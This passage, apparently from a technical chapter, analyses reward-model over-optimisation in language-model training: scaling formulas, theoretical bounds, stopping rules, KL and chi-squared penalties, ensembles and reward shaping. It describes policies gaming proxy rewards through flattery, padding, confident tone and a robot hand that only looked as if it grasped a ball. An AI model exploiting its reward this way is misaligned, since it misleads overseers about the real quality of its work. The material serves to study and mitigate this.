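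Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then tested it up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well. This is much better evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they had already seen.

The fall also rules out independent normal noise as the whole explanation, because under that model the true value can only rise with the score. Gao and colleagues think ordinary noise explains why the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy from the start. They attribute the later fall mostly to extremal Goodhart, where optimisation takes the answers outside the range the proxy learned from. The shape of the curve alone can't confirm this, since heavy-tailed noise also produces a rise and a fall. Kwa and colleagues found light tails, which makes the extremal Goodhart explanation more likely,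 but they studied other reward models.

Larger proxies were more robust to optimisation, with β shrinking smoothly as the proxy grew. Training on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, even large proxies were barely better than chance. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from optimisation and peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller one. This comparison covered only two policy sizes, so the result may not hold generally.

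### Where the peak lies

For best-of-n, the slope of R is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β). For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, and the gain is 1.25.

The best-of-n divergence, ln n − (n − 1)/n, reaches 6.25 when n is about 1,400.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
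| 150 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.20 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 22,000 | 9.0 | 3.00 | 1.20 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The curve is very flat near the top. Going from 150 samples to 1,400 adds only 0.05 to the gain, so a team that stops well short of the peak loses little and has a margin if its estimate is wrong. By this formula, the gain returns to zero at 25 nats. Best-of-n would need about 200 billion samples per question to get there, so in practice it doesn't show how bad over-optimisation could get. Reinforcement learning can go that far without drawing so many samples per question.

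For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, d is 2.7, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 7.4 nats. But a team cannot measure the peak with best-of-n and then stop reinforcement learning at the same number of nats. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the answers and to over-optimise them. The two methods were more alike when compared at the same proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher gold score at its peak.

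### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and similar methods skip the reward model and use the comparisons to adjust the policy directly, making preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones. With no reward model to exploit, one might expect no over-optimisation.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall in quality. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using three direct alignment algorithms and seven settings for how far the policy could move. They used GPT-4 to compare the results with reference summaries and treated the share of wins as a substitute for a gold score. The policies that could move furthest did best after a quarter of the data, then got worse before finishing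 one pass through it. The smallest model got worse almost immediately, while the largest declined little or not at all with IPO, one of the three algorithms.

The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these curves, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The data support a rise and a fall but don't settle the exact shape, so I would not trust either formula far beyond the measured range.

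Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to how loosely the comparisons constrain the policy. Suppose there are three possible answers, and two raters compared the first two and disagreed. The training loss is lowest whenever the policy gives those two equal probability. The policy can do this by giving each of them half the time, or by always giving the third answer, which nobody has judged. Real comparisons also cover a tiny fraction of possible answers, so training can move probability to answers that no rater has seen. All three methods did this in a toy task with a single comparison.

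### How much the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of comparison data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, each possible answer has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A given question makes each answer a candidate with probability p. If a policy has moved by at most K nats and the data contain M comparisons, its expected gain over the starting policy is at most

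σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. With σ = 1, p = 0.01 and M = 300,000, the logarithm is 8.7, so the bound stops rising at a gain of 4.2, once the policy has moved 8.7 nats. Doubling the data raises the maximum gain under the bound by only 4%.

The proof bounds the gain in two ways. The first uses a general inequality: for any quantity f, the average of f under a new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under the old one. Let f be t times the reward's excess over its mean, for some positive number t. The starting policy knows nothing about the rewards, so under it the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

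gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The other bound comes from counting the answers in the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are candidates for a given question. The data contain no information about any other answer, so choosing one outside this set gains nothing on average. The policy can therefore do no better than choose the best candidate, and the best of N independent normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 ln N) on average. The extra 1 in the formula allows for falling back on an average answer.

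Aouad and colleagues also show that a good choice of comparisons gets within a constant factor of this limit. They advise increasing K in line with ln(pM), since a smaller K wastes data and a larger one risks over-optimisation. Their theory supports only the claim about a smaller K. It predicts that the expected true reward levels off as K grows, because their proxy is the best possible estimate of the reward given the data, and optimising such an estimate harder never lowers the expected true reward. If the expected true reward does fall, the reward model must be making errors that this ideal proxy does not make.

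### Testing the logarithm

Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and tested each proxy on 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions. For every M, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached, then compared four formulas for how this peak grows with M.

| Peak gain grows with | R² for the 0.6-billion proxy, noiseless labels |
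|---|---|
| √(ln M) | 0.992 |
| ln M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The results clearly support slow, logarithmic growth, but they don't clearly support √(ln M) over ln M, because ln M only doubles over this range and both curves are nearly straight. With noiseless labels, however, √(ln M) fit significantly better than ln M for the two larger proxies.

When noise changed about a third of the labels, R² fell to between 0.947 and 0.963, and ln M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy. The abstract's range of 97% to 99% covers only the noiseless labels.

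The experiment has two other limits. Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding questions, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered two questions and the largest covered a thousand. The gain may come more from the variety of questions than from the number of comparisons. They also did not train any policies. They used best-of-n and reweighted the sampled answers to imitate an ideal form of reinforcement learning, but real training can reach answers that the starting policy would not produce in 8,192 attempts.

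Collecting more comparisons of the same kind is a slow way to make a reward safe to optimise further. If the peak is too low, pairs that separate features, or better measurements of the features, will probably help more than another 100,000 ordinary comparisons.

### What an unexamined outcome is worth

Marklund and colleagues use a similar model in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* but reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. In both models, outcomes have independent rewards, so learning the value of one doesn't help predict the value of another. In Aouad and colleagues' model, an outcome that nobody has examined is as good as the starting policy's average answer, so an optimiser that runs out of information stops improving. In Marklund and colleagues' model, an unexamined outcome is far worse than the starting point. For example, an untrained robot falls over and does little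 harm, but a highly capable robot pursuing an arbitrary goal may rearrange the world to suit that goal.

Their theorem gives the information about U that a proxy must contain to keep the average true value above a safety threshold s:

information in bits ≥ (1/a) · D(s ‖ b)

Here b is slightly above the average true value from optimising an arbitrary reward. D is the KL divergence, in bits, between a coin that lands heads with probability s and one that lands heads with probability b. The number a is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. If most outcomes are unattainable, the proxy has to identify about 1/a safe outcomes rather than just one.

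With s = 0.5 and b = 0.01, D is 2.3 bits. If a is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, and therefore at least 2.3 million comparisons, since each comparison supplies at most one bit. If a is one in a thousand, the minimum is 2,300. Marklund and colleagues suggest that 1/a could be in the millions or billions for a coding agent, but they don't measure it, and the conclusion depends heavily on its value. They also consider outcomes that fall into groups of equal value, so that one judgement covers a whole group. This doesn't help if the outcomes in each group are either all attainable or all unattainable.

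The right model depends on what the system can do. If it chooses among chat answers that its starting policy might well have given, an unexamined answer is usually ordinary, so a plateau or a mild decline is plausible. An agent that can run code and change its surroundings can reach many outcomes that its starting policy would never have produced.

Marklund and colleagues prove that even in the more pessimistic model, optimising some proxy by a limited amount improves on the uninformed starting point, however little information the designer can supply. This requires that some of the best uninformed policies can turn out better than others. The theorem does not give the right amount of optimisation, so a team still has to find it by measurement.

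### A measuring procedure

A team can estimate the best-of-n curve before it trains any policy.

1. Choose a gold judge that is stronger than the proxy and learned from different data. Keep it out of training.

2. Take a few hundred questions of the kind the system will receive. Sample about 1,000 answers to each from the starting policy, and score them all with both the proxy and the gold judge.

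3. Estimate the gold score of best-of-n for many values of n from the same pool. Rank the N answers to a question by proxy score, lowest first. The answer ranked i wins a random draw of n in C(i − 1, n − 1) out of C(N, n) cases, where C counts the ways to choose. Weight the gold scores by these chances and average over the questions. Suppose four answers have gold scores of 0, 1, 3 and 2 in proxy order. The estimates for n = 1 to 4 are 1.5, 2.17, 2.25 and 2. The last depends on a single answer, so the largest n should stay well below the size of the pool.

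4. Subtract the score at n = 1 to get the gain R, and divide it by d. If the best-of-n formula holds, R/d = α − βd, which is a straight line. In the illustration above, R/d is 0.73 at n = 16 and 0.60 at n = 150. These two points give β = 0.2 and α = 1, and so predict the peak at 1,400. Leave the largest values of n out of the fit and check whether it predicts them.

5. Look at the errors among the highest-scoring answers, after putting both scores on the same scale. For each size x, take the errors larger than x and calculate how far they exceed x on average. This excess shrinks as x grows if the errors are normal, stays constant if they are exponential and grows if they follow a power law.

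6. During reinforcement learning, save the policy at intervals and measure its proxy score, gold score and KL divergence. Plot the gold score against the proxy score when comparing with the best-of-n curve. This curve is also what a team needs for setting a KL penalty or a stopping rule.

The curve is so flat that measuring it takes many questions. Results on single questions are very erratic, and only the average follows the formula. If the difference in score between two values of n has a standard deviation of 0.5 across questions, 400 questions give a standard error of 0.025, which is just enough to detect a fall of 0.05. A team should also draw separate curves for different kinds of question, since a steady average can hide a decline in one of them.

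The best-of-n curve can't reveal a flaw in the reward that none of the samples exploit. Reinforcement learning may still find a trick too rare to appear in the pool, so the curve is an early test and can't replace measurements during training.

### The gold reward is also a proxy

The procedure measures how far the proxy departs from the gold judge, which has errors of its own. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their experiment. Their proxies learned from the gold judge's labels, so any mistake in those labels counted as quality. The curves leave out the gap between the labels and what people want, and real quality could start to decline before the gold score peaks.

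One of their examples, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", shows the problem. With n = 10, the proxy selected the right answer, "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With n = 1,000, it selected an answer about a tornado, which scored −0.34. With n = 30,000, it selected an answer about potholes, which scored 0.55. A team relying on the gold score would conclude that the largest search had found the best answer.

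Errors that the two models share are the most dangerous. If both learned from raters who like a confident tone, the policy can sound more and more confident while both scores rise, and the curve will have no peak. A second gold judge from another developer helps only if its training data came from raters with different preferences.

Human raters therefore need to check the curve at a few points. They can compare answers from the estimated peak with answers from an earlier point, such as n = 150 in the illustration, without knowing which is which. If they don't prefer the answers from the peak, the team should stop at the earlier point, whatever the gold score is. Raters can also be fooled, as with a robot hand Gao and colleagues mention, which learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. For a health assistant, the raters should include clinicians with enough time to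 look up the dose.

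## Limiting the damage during training

A team can measure the curve to estimate roughly how much optimisation the reward can take, but this doesn't make the reward safer. The team can stop near the peak, keep the policy close to where it started, lower doubtful scores, combine the features differently or ask raters for new comparisons. Most of these choices reduce true value somewhat even when nothing would have gone wrong without them, and several only delay the decline.

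### Stopping before the turn

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain geometrically why the true reward often rises and then falls. Like Skalse and colleagues, they represent a policy by its visit counts for each action in each state. Each expected reward is a weighted sum of these counts, so it rises fastest in one direction. The achievable counts fill a flat-sided solid whose corners are policies that never act at random.

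Training starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees. When the policy reaches a side of the solid, it has to turn and move along that side. The new direction still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward. Each turn takes the path further from the proxy's direction, so the risk grows as training continues.

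The two-feature example has the same geometry if both objectives are weighted sums. Let V = 2x + y, as before, and let U = x + 2y, which is at an angle of 36.9 degrees to V. From (5, 3), the fastest way to raise V leads to (6.33, 3.67), where the answer is full and U has risen from 11 to 13.67. The path then turns and follows the frontier to (10, 0), where U has fallen to 10.

A team doesn't know the direction of U, but it may be able to set an upper limit θ on the angle between U and V. If a step is at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, some possible U within that limit falls along the step once φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees. The rule is therefore to stop when

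(gain in V) / (distance moved) < sin θ · (fastest possible rate of gain in V)

The paper's pseudocode has this inequality reversed, but its corollary has it right. In the example, V rises by 2.24 per unit of distance at first and by 0.71 along the frontier. With θ at 36.9 degrees, the threshold is 1.34, so the rule stops training at (6.33, 3.67), just before U starts to fall.

The rule would stop at the same point if the true objective were 3x + 2y, which is 7 degrees from V. That objective rises from 21 to 26.33 as training reaches the frontier, then to 30 at (10, 0), so stopping early gives up 41% of the gain. To continue along the frontier, the team would need to know that the angle between the true objective and V was below 18.4 degrees.

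Karwowski and colleagues also derive an objective that maximises the worst case over every U within the limit, without following a particular training path. It rewards visit counts that point in the proxy's direction and penalises the part that points elsewhere, more heavily as θ grows. In the example, maximising it gives (6.67, 3.33), which scores 13.33 under the least favourable U, compared with 12.47 at the point where the stopping rule halts training.

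They tested the rule in small grids, trees and random environments with up to 512 states. For each true reward, they generated ten proxies at increasing distances from it. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. The stopping rule prevented every fall but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. In the other four-fifths of cases, there was no such fall to prevent. The 19.3% is not an estimate for real projects, because they generated the rewards at random.

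If the limit on θ is too low, the rule may offer no protection. A team that assumed 15 degrees in the first example would go all the way to (10, 0). The calculation also needs visit counts, which take a lot of resources to estimate in large environments.

John Wentworth objected, in the discussion of a blog post about the paper, also titled *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, that Goodhart's law is about generalisation, not approximation. If a proxy V is always within ε of the true objective U, the outcome with the highest V has a U within 2ε of the maximum. In the standard examples, such as the cobra bounty, the proxy is not roughly right once behaviour changes. One of the paper's authors replied that the paper's angle between rewards gives equal weight to all states and actions, so two rewards can look close on familiar behaviour and still be far apart by this measure. The author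 also conceded that many of the quantities are "quite hard to approximate".

Another commenter suspected that the rule would stop training too early to be useful. In a Mario game where the proxy rewards moving right, early training also makes the character fall into more pits. A reward for falling into pits would therefore rise at first too, and the rule might have to protect it as well. Someone pointed out in reply that the limit on the angle can exclude objectives so opposed to the proxy. This makes it even more important to choose the limit well.

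For a language model, it is more practical to decide when to stop by comparing the proxy with a gold judge and human raters. The geometry can still help people decide when to check. If the policy is moving as fast as before but the proxy is rising much more slowly, people should compare the policy's answers before training continues.

### Penalising distance from the start

Under a KL penalty of strength λ, a move away from the starting policy is worthwhile only if it raises the reward by more than it raises the penalty. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty affected the gold score much as stopping training early did. The penalty takes little compute to calculate for a language model, and it works well against tricks that are rare and only modestly overvalued. If one starting answer in a million uses a trick, answers with the trick must score 13.8λ higher than other answers before they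 make up half of the optimised policy's output.

But some errors are large enough to outweigh any such penalty. Kwa and colleagues prove this by choosing a high score t and raising the total probability of all answers above t to c/t. These answers score at least t, so the average reward rises by about c or more. The KL divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which their probability increased. With heavy-tailed scores, this logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence falls towards zero as t rises.

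For example, suppose c is 10 and the chance of a score above t is 1/t³. With t = 1,000, the policy gives such answers 1% of the time, and the KL divergence is 0.15 nats. With t = 100,000, the divergence falls to 0.002 nats, and the gain is at least as large. If the chance is exp(−t) instead, the tail is light and the divergence stays near 10 nats at both values of t.

This proves that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow during training with an ordinary penalty. They are more worried about a fixed limit on divergence. Once a policy reaches the limit, it can raise its average score by making its rare exploits more extreme, and its other answers may get worse to keep the total divergence within the limit.

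The light tails found in existing reward models make this less likely. A search for text that a 7-billion-parameter reward model scores highly found only poor exploits. A policy that produced the best of them 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 points but diverge from the original model by 13.4 nats.

Light-tailed errors are not enough to make optimisation safe, however. If they are also independent of quality, the true value can grow without limit as the penalty weakens. Kwa and colleagues show how this can fail with a reward that is exactly right about very good and very bad answers but noisy about middling ones. If quality has a standard deviation of 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2 and affects only answers within 1 unit of the average, then nearly all the highest scores go to middling answers. Average quality approaches 1 under strong selection, however high the scores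 go. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but higher scores favour the better end of the middling range.)

### A stronger penalty

Laidlaw and colleagues propose penalising the chi-squared divergence (χ²) instead of KL divergence. χ² is the average of how many times more common each outcome has become, minus 1. KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio. If an answer goes from one in 100,000 of a policy's answers to 1% of them, the KL divergence is only 0.06 nats, but χ² is about 10.

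They prove a lower bound on the change in true reward. Let r be the correlation between V and U under the starting policy π₀, and let σ_V and σ_U be their standard deviations there. For a new policy π,

[J_U(π) − J_U(π₀)] / σ_U ≥ (1/r) · { [J_V(π) − J_V(π₀)] / σ_V − √((1 − r²) · χ²) }

The expression in braces is the gain in proxy reward minus an allowance for how far the policy has moved. If it is positive, the true reward must have risen.

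In the earlier example, a one-in-a-million trick inflates the score by 10,000. If the score is otherwise exact and true values have a standard deviation of 1, then r is 0.1 and σ_V is about 10. A policy that uses the trick 1% of the time gains 100 points, or 9.95 standard deviations. The allowance is also 9.95, so the bound guarantees no improvement. This is correct if the answers that use the trick are no better than the others. The theorem assumes finite standard deviations, so it does not cover the heaviest tails.

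The proposal also changes the penalty to compare two policies' visit counts, which include the situations they reach. The usual penalty compares the actions they take in the same situation. In the glucose simulator, the proxy puts too much weight on reducing insulin costs. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time takes nearly the same actions as the starting policy, but the patient's glucose can drift far outside the healthy range.

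| Setting | Starting policy | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visit counts | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Glucose monitoring (thousands) | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Pandemic mitigation | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |

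Both penalties avoided the collapses that Laidlaw and colleagues saw without any penalty. In the glucose simulator, the chi-squared penalty also gained 86% of what training on the true reward did, while the usual penalty gained nothing. In the pandemic simulator, it gained only 11%. For the language model, the two penalties differ by less than the spread between runs with the KL penalty. (A single written answer leads to no later situations, so comparing visit counts is the same as comparing actions there.)

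For these results, the researchers used the true reward to choose the best strength for each penalty. The theory suggests a strength of σ_V · √(1 − r²), but a team has to estimate r from human judgements. Estimating the divergence of visit counts also requires training a second network to distinguish the two policies' behaviour. This extra work is most likely to be worthwhile for agents that take many steps, because small changes in their actions can accumulate.

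Neither penalty does much to prevent a fault that is already common. If half the starting policy's answers flatter the user, a policy that always flatters has a KL divergence of only 0.69 nats from the starting policy and a χ² divergence of 1. Both penalties also discourage good answers that the starting policy rarely gives.

### Discounting uncertain scores

Another approach is to train several reward models and penalize answers whose scores vary widely between them. Suppose five models give a plain answer scores of 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0, and a padded answer scores of 5, 1, 4, 0 and 3. The padded answer has the higher average, 2.6 against 2.0. Subtracting one standard deviation from each average reverses the order, giving the padded answer 0.75 and the plain one 1.94. Using each answer's lowest score instead of its average also reverses the order.

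Coste, Anwar and colleagues reported in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2024) that such ensembles reduce overoptimization. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues concluded in *Helping or Herding?* (2024) that they reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. An ensemble does not reveal an error that all its members share, just as a gold judge does not catch the errors it shares with the proxy.

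Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, measured how well disagreement among preference models predicts error. They trained five models on separate sets of prompts and compared their average prediction with the choice of a language model that stood in for human judgement. The average prediction was wrong on 24.3% of new comparisons overall, on 40.6% of the tenth where the models disagreed most, and on 8.0% of the tenth where they disagreed least. The models disagreed more on a randomly chosen wrong prediction than on a randomly chosen right one about 67% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

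Disagreement between the models therefore helps identify errors but misses many of them. Removing the most disputed tenth of comparisons would remove only about 17% of the errors. Those figures also come from a fixed set of comparisons, and a policy trained with a penalty for disagreement will tend towards errors the models share.

Later work also accounts for disagreement among annotators. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reduces the weight of a reward when an ensemble disagrees about an action's long-term value or when annotators give the action different rewards. The paper reports up to 93.6% fewer reward-hacking incidents than its baselines. The tests used small grid worlds and simulated robots, with synthetic annotators, so the result is weak evidence about language models.

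Singha's method assumes that the expected error is no larger than some increasing function of the uncertainty. This is plausible for an unfamiliar state but false for a bias that every annotator shares. Annotators can also disagree because people want different things, and then the discount for uncertainty favours bland answers over ones that some people value highly.

Discounting uncertain answers by multiplying their scores can make bad ones look better, because halving a score of −2 gives −1. Subtracting a penalty avoids this but can break monotonicity, even when every model in the ensemble is monotone. Suppose one of five models adds 10 points for each unit of accuracy and the others add nothing. Each unit then raises the average by 2 and the standard deviation by 4, so the average minus one standard deviation falls by 2. The minimum of several monotone scores is always monotone, so it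 is the safer choice for a team that needs the dominance guarantee, although it can stay the same when an answer improves.

### Caps, diminishing returns and minimums

The remedies so far keep the features' weights unchanged. A designer can also change the shape of the reward so that no feature is worth pursuing alone. The table compares four monotone rewards when x + y is at most 10. The last two columns give the value of the chosen outcome under two possible true objectives.

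| Reward | Outcome chosen | If U = √x + √y (best 4.47) | If U = x + 0.1y (best 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x + y | (10, 0) | 3.16 | 10 |
| 2·min(x, 6) + y | (6, 4) | 4.45 | 6.4 |
| 2√x + √y | (8, 2) | 4.24 | 8.2 |
| min(x, y) | (5, 5) | 4.47 | 5.5 |

Capping x at 6 nearly removes the damage under the first objective, because adding facts beyond that point no longer raises the score. Diminishing returns also help, even though 2√x + √y still gives the facts twice the weight they should have. The minimum works best, because the score rises only when the answer's weaker feature improves.

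The ranking changes completely under the second objective, where people care mostly about x. The reward min(x, y) gives half the available room to y, which is worth only a tenth as much, so it achieves 5.5 out of a possible 10. The plain weighted sum achieves the full 10. All four rewards satisfy monotonicity, so a designer cannot use it to choose among them. The designer has to find out how much of one attribute people would give up for another, and whether that changes as an answer has more of one and less of the other.

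The minimum also depends on the units of each score, so choosing the scales amounts to choosing weights, even though none appear in the formula. If the clarity score runs to 100 instead of 10, the minimum becomes min(x, 10y), which leads to (9.1, 0.9) and a U of 3.97 under the first objective.

Caps that are too low create another problem. If x and y both have a cap of 4, an answer can reach both caps with 2 units left over, and any minor term in the reward will determine how the policy uses them. Caps and minimums also don't make a feature harder to fake. When the weakest feature is easy to fake, a minimum gives the policy a strong incentive to fake it.

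Capping each answer's total score helps against rare, extreme errors. With a maximum of 10, an exploit that appears in 1% of answers can add only about 0.1 points to the average, instead of the 100 it would add if it scored 10,000. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents their worst case, but they warn against bounding the average reward instead. With heavy-tailed scores, a policy could use a few exploits to bring the average close to its limit, at almost no KL divergence, which would leave little reward to gain from improving the other answers.

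How much harm a cap does depends on whether extreme outcomes matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose profits are heavy-tailed. If its designer caps the rewards for gains and losses, the agent has no reason to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one. By contrast, researchers training agents on Atari games have limited each change in score to between −1 and 1 without causing problems.

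### Scaling each dimension separately

In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) use a preference model that compares answers along three learned dimensions. For each question, the policy writes eight answers, and the algorithm calculates how well each answer does against the other seven on each dimension. It rescales the scores on each dimension to a standard deviation of 1 within the group, and only then adds them together with positive weights. The total replaces the single advantage that GRPO would use.

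Here is a smaller group of four answers, with two dimensions that have equal weight:

| Answer | Style | Accuracy | Plain sum | Sum after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1.02 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 2 | −0.13 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.76 |
| D | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.39 |

The stylish but inaccurate answer D wins easily on the plain sum and comes second after rescaling. Raising its style score to 1,000 would make no difference, since one outlier in a group of four can't be more than 1.73 standard deviations from the average. But D still has a positive advantage, so this update would make it more common too.

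The paper proves that the method scores a balanced answer above one that exploits a single dimension if the exploiting answer's weighted losses on the other dimensions exceed its weighted gain on that one. This is true of any weighted sum, so the protection depends on whether rescaling makes the condition hold. Rescaling can also do harm when all the answers are almost equally accurate, because it makes tiny differences in accuracy count as much as large differences in safety.

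A controller checks whether one dimension is starting to dominate by comparing each dimension's share of the variance between answers with its share at the start of training. If the shares have changed too much, it reduces the weight of the dimensions whose shares have grown and strengthens the KL penalty.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with the method won 56.51% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo's answers, after correction for length. GRPO with an ordinary reward model of the same size won 41.92%. With only one dimension, the method won 44.21%, so most of the improvement came from having several. Scaling all the dimensions together lowered the win rate by about 4 percentage points and made answers about 30% longer. The controller made little difference at first but added 3.67 points after three passes through the data and 8.65 after five. A controller with too sensitive a threshold did worse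 than no controller, because it suppressed useful changes along with harmful ones.

This is good evidence that separate scaling can delay a decline, although a language model judged the comparisons and the experiments used one starting model and one preference dataset. The dimensions are learned, like the non-negative factors in Duan and colleagues' reward, so a designer cannot assume that each represents an attribute people care about. Umer and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot recover a quality the preference model does not represent, and that rescaling amplifies any biases in that model.

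### Retraining on the policy's own answers

When a policy starts producing answers unlike those the raters compared, the most direct remedy is to have raters compare answers sampled from the current policy. The team adds these comparisons to the old data, refits the reward model and continues training. Karwowski and colleagues suggest combining this with their stopping rule, so that the team collects more information about the reward whenever the rule would otherwise end training.

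New comparisons help only if the reward model can represent the preferences they record. Suppose the policy trained on 2x + y has reached (10, 0), and raters whose true objective is √x + √y prefer (6, 4). For a weighted sum ax + by to rank (6, 4) higher, 6a + 4b must exceed 10a, so b must exceed a. Optimising the refitted reward then moves the policy to (0, 10). Raters prefer (6, 4) to this too, which requires a to exceed b. No weighted sum satisfies both comparisons, so retraining moves the policy from one bad corner to the other. A monotone reward with diminishing returns could satisfy both.

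Labels are expensive and most pairs of answers improve the reward model little, so it matters which pairs are compared. Formenti and colleagues choose them with a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. Both players are language models. The first, the Leader, writes an answer that should cause little disagreement among the five preference models. The second, the Follower, reads that answer and writes an alternative that should cause as much disagreement as possible. Pairs with high disagreement become candidates for human labelling.

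Training the two players raised average disagreement on new prompts, measured as the variance of the predicted preference, from 0.0051 to 0.0139. It also raised the share of pairs above a fixed disagreement threshold from 10.0% to 33.7%. The share of all pairs that were above the threshold and that the ensemble got wrong rose from 4.4% to 9.6%.

Labelling pairs, however, takes more effort than generating them. The ensemble misjudged 29.7% of the trained players' pairs above the threshold, compared with roughly 44% of the untrained models' pairs above the threshold and 34.3% of the untrained models' pairs overall. A team with a fixed labelling budget might therefore find more errors by generating many ordinary pairs and labelling the most disputed. The game could still be worthwhile if it finds errors that an optimiser is more likely to exploit, but the experiment did not test this.

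Formenti and colleagues also did not retrain the preference models on the errors they found. They write that it "remains to be established" whether doing so makes the models more robust. They describe an earlier method, Adv-RM (2025), in which a single generator searches for answers that two reward models disagree about and that the target model scores highly. Requiring a high score brings the search closer to what an optimiser would find. Both methods rely on disagreement between models, so neither will reliably find an error that all the models share.

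Some of the new comparisons should therefore use the current policy's ordinary answers, whether or not the reward models disagree about them. Raters should compare these with answers from earlier checkpoints, and the team should keep some comparisons out of training to test the new reward model. The team has to repeat this work every round. If the raters also miss the fault, each round reinforces the reward model's mistake.

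### Matching remedies to causes

The right remedy depends on why the reward fails. The remedies in the middle column of the table can remove the cause if the team carries them out well. Those in the last column limit or postpone the loss, and the failure can return under stronger optimisation.

| Cause of failure | Remedies that address it | Remedies that only delay or limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong trade-off between measured features | Comparisons that separate the features; a cap, diminishing returns or a minimum that matches people's preferences | Stopping early; KL or χ² penalty; scaling dimensions separately |
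| Attribute missing from the reward | Measuring and rewarding it, or holding it fixed | Stopping early; KL or χ² penalty; caps on the included features |
| Feature that is easy to fake | A better measurement; a new feature that needs a separate trick; blocking the trick | Stopping early; KL or χ² penalty, if the trick is rare at the start; caps |
| Reward model wrong about unfamiliar answers | Retraining on the current policy's answers, with a model flexible enough to fit them | Stopping early; KL or χ² penalty; ensemble discount |
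| Rare answers with enormous scores | A cap on each answer's score, if extreme true values are unimportant | χ² penalty; ensemble discount, if the models disagree; a KL penalty may fail |
| Error shared by all the reward models | New judgements from people or tests without that error | Stopping early; KL or χ² penalty; an ensemble discount does not help |
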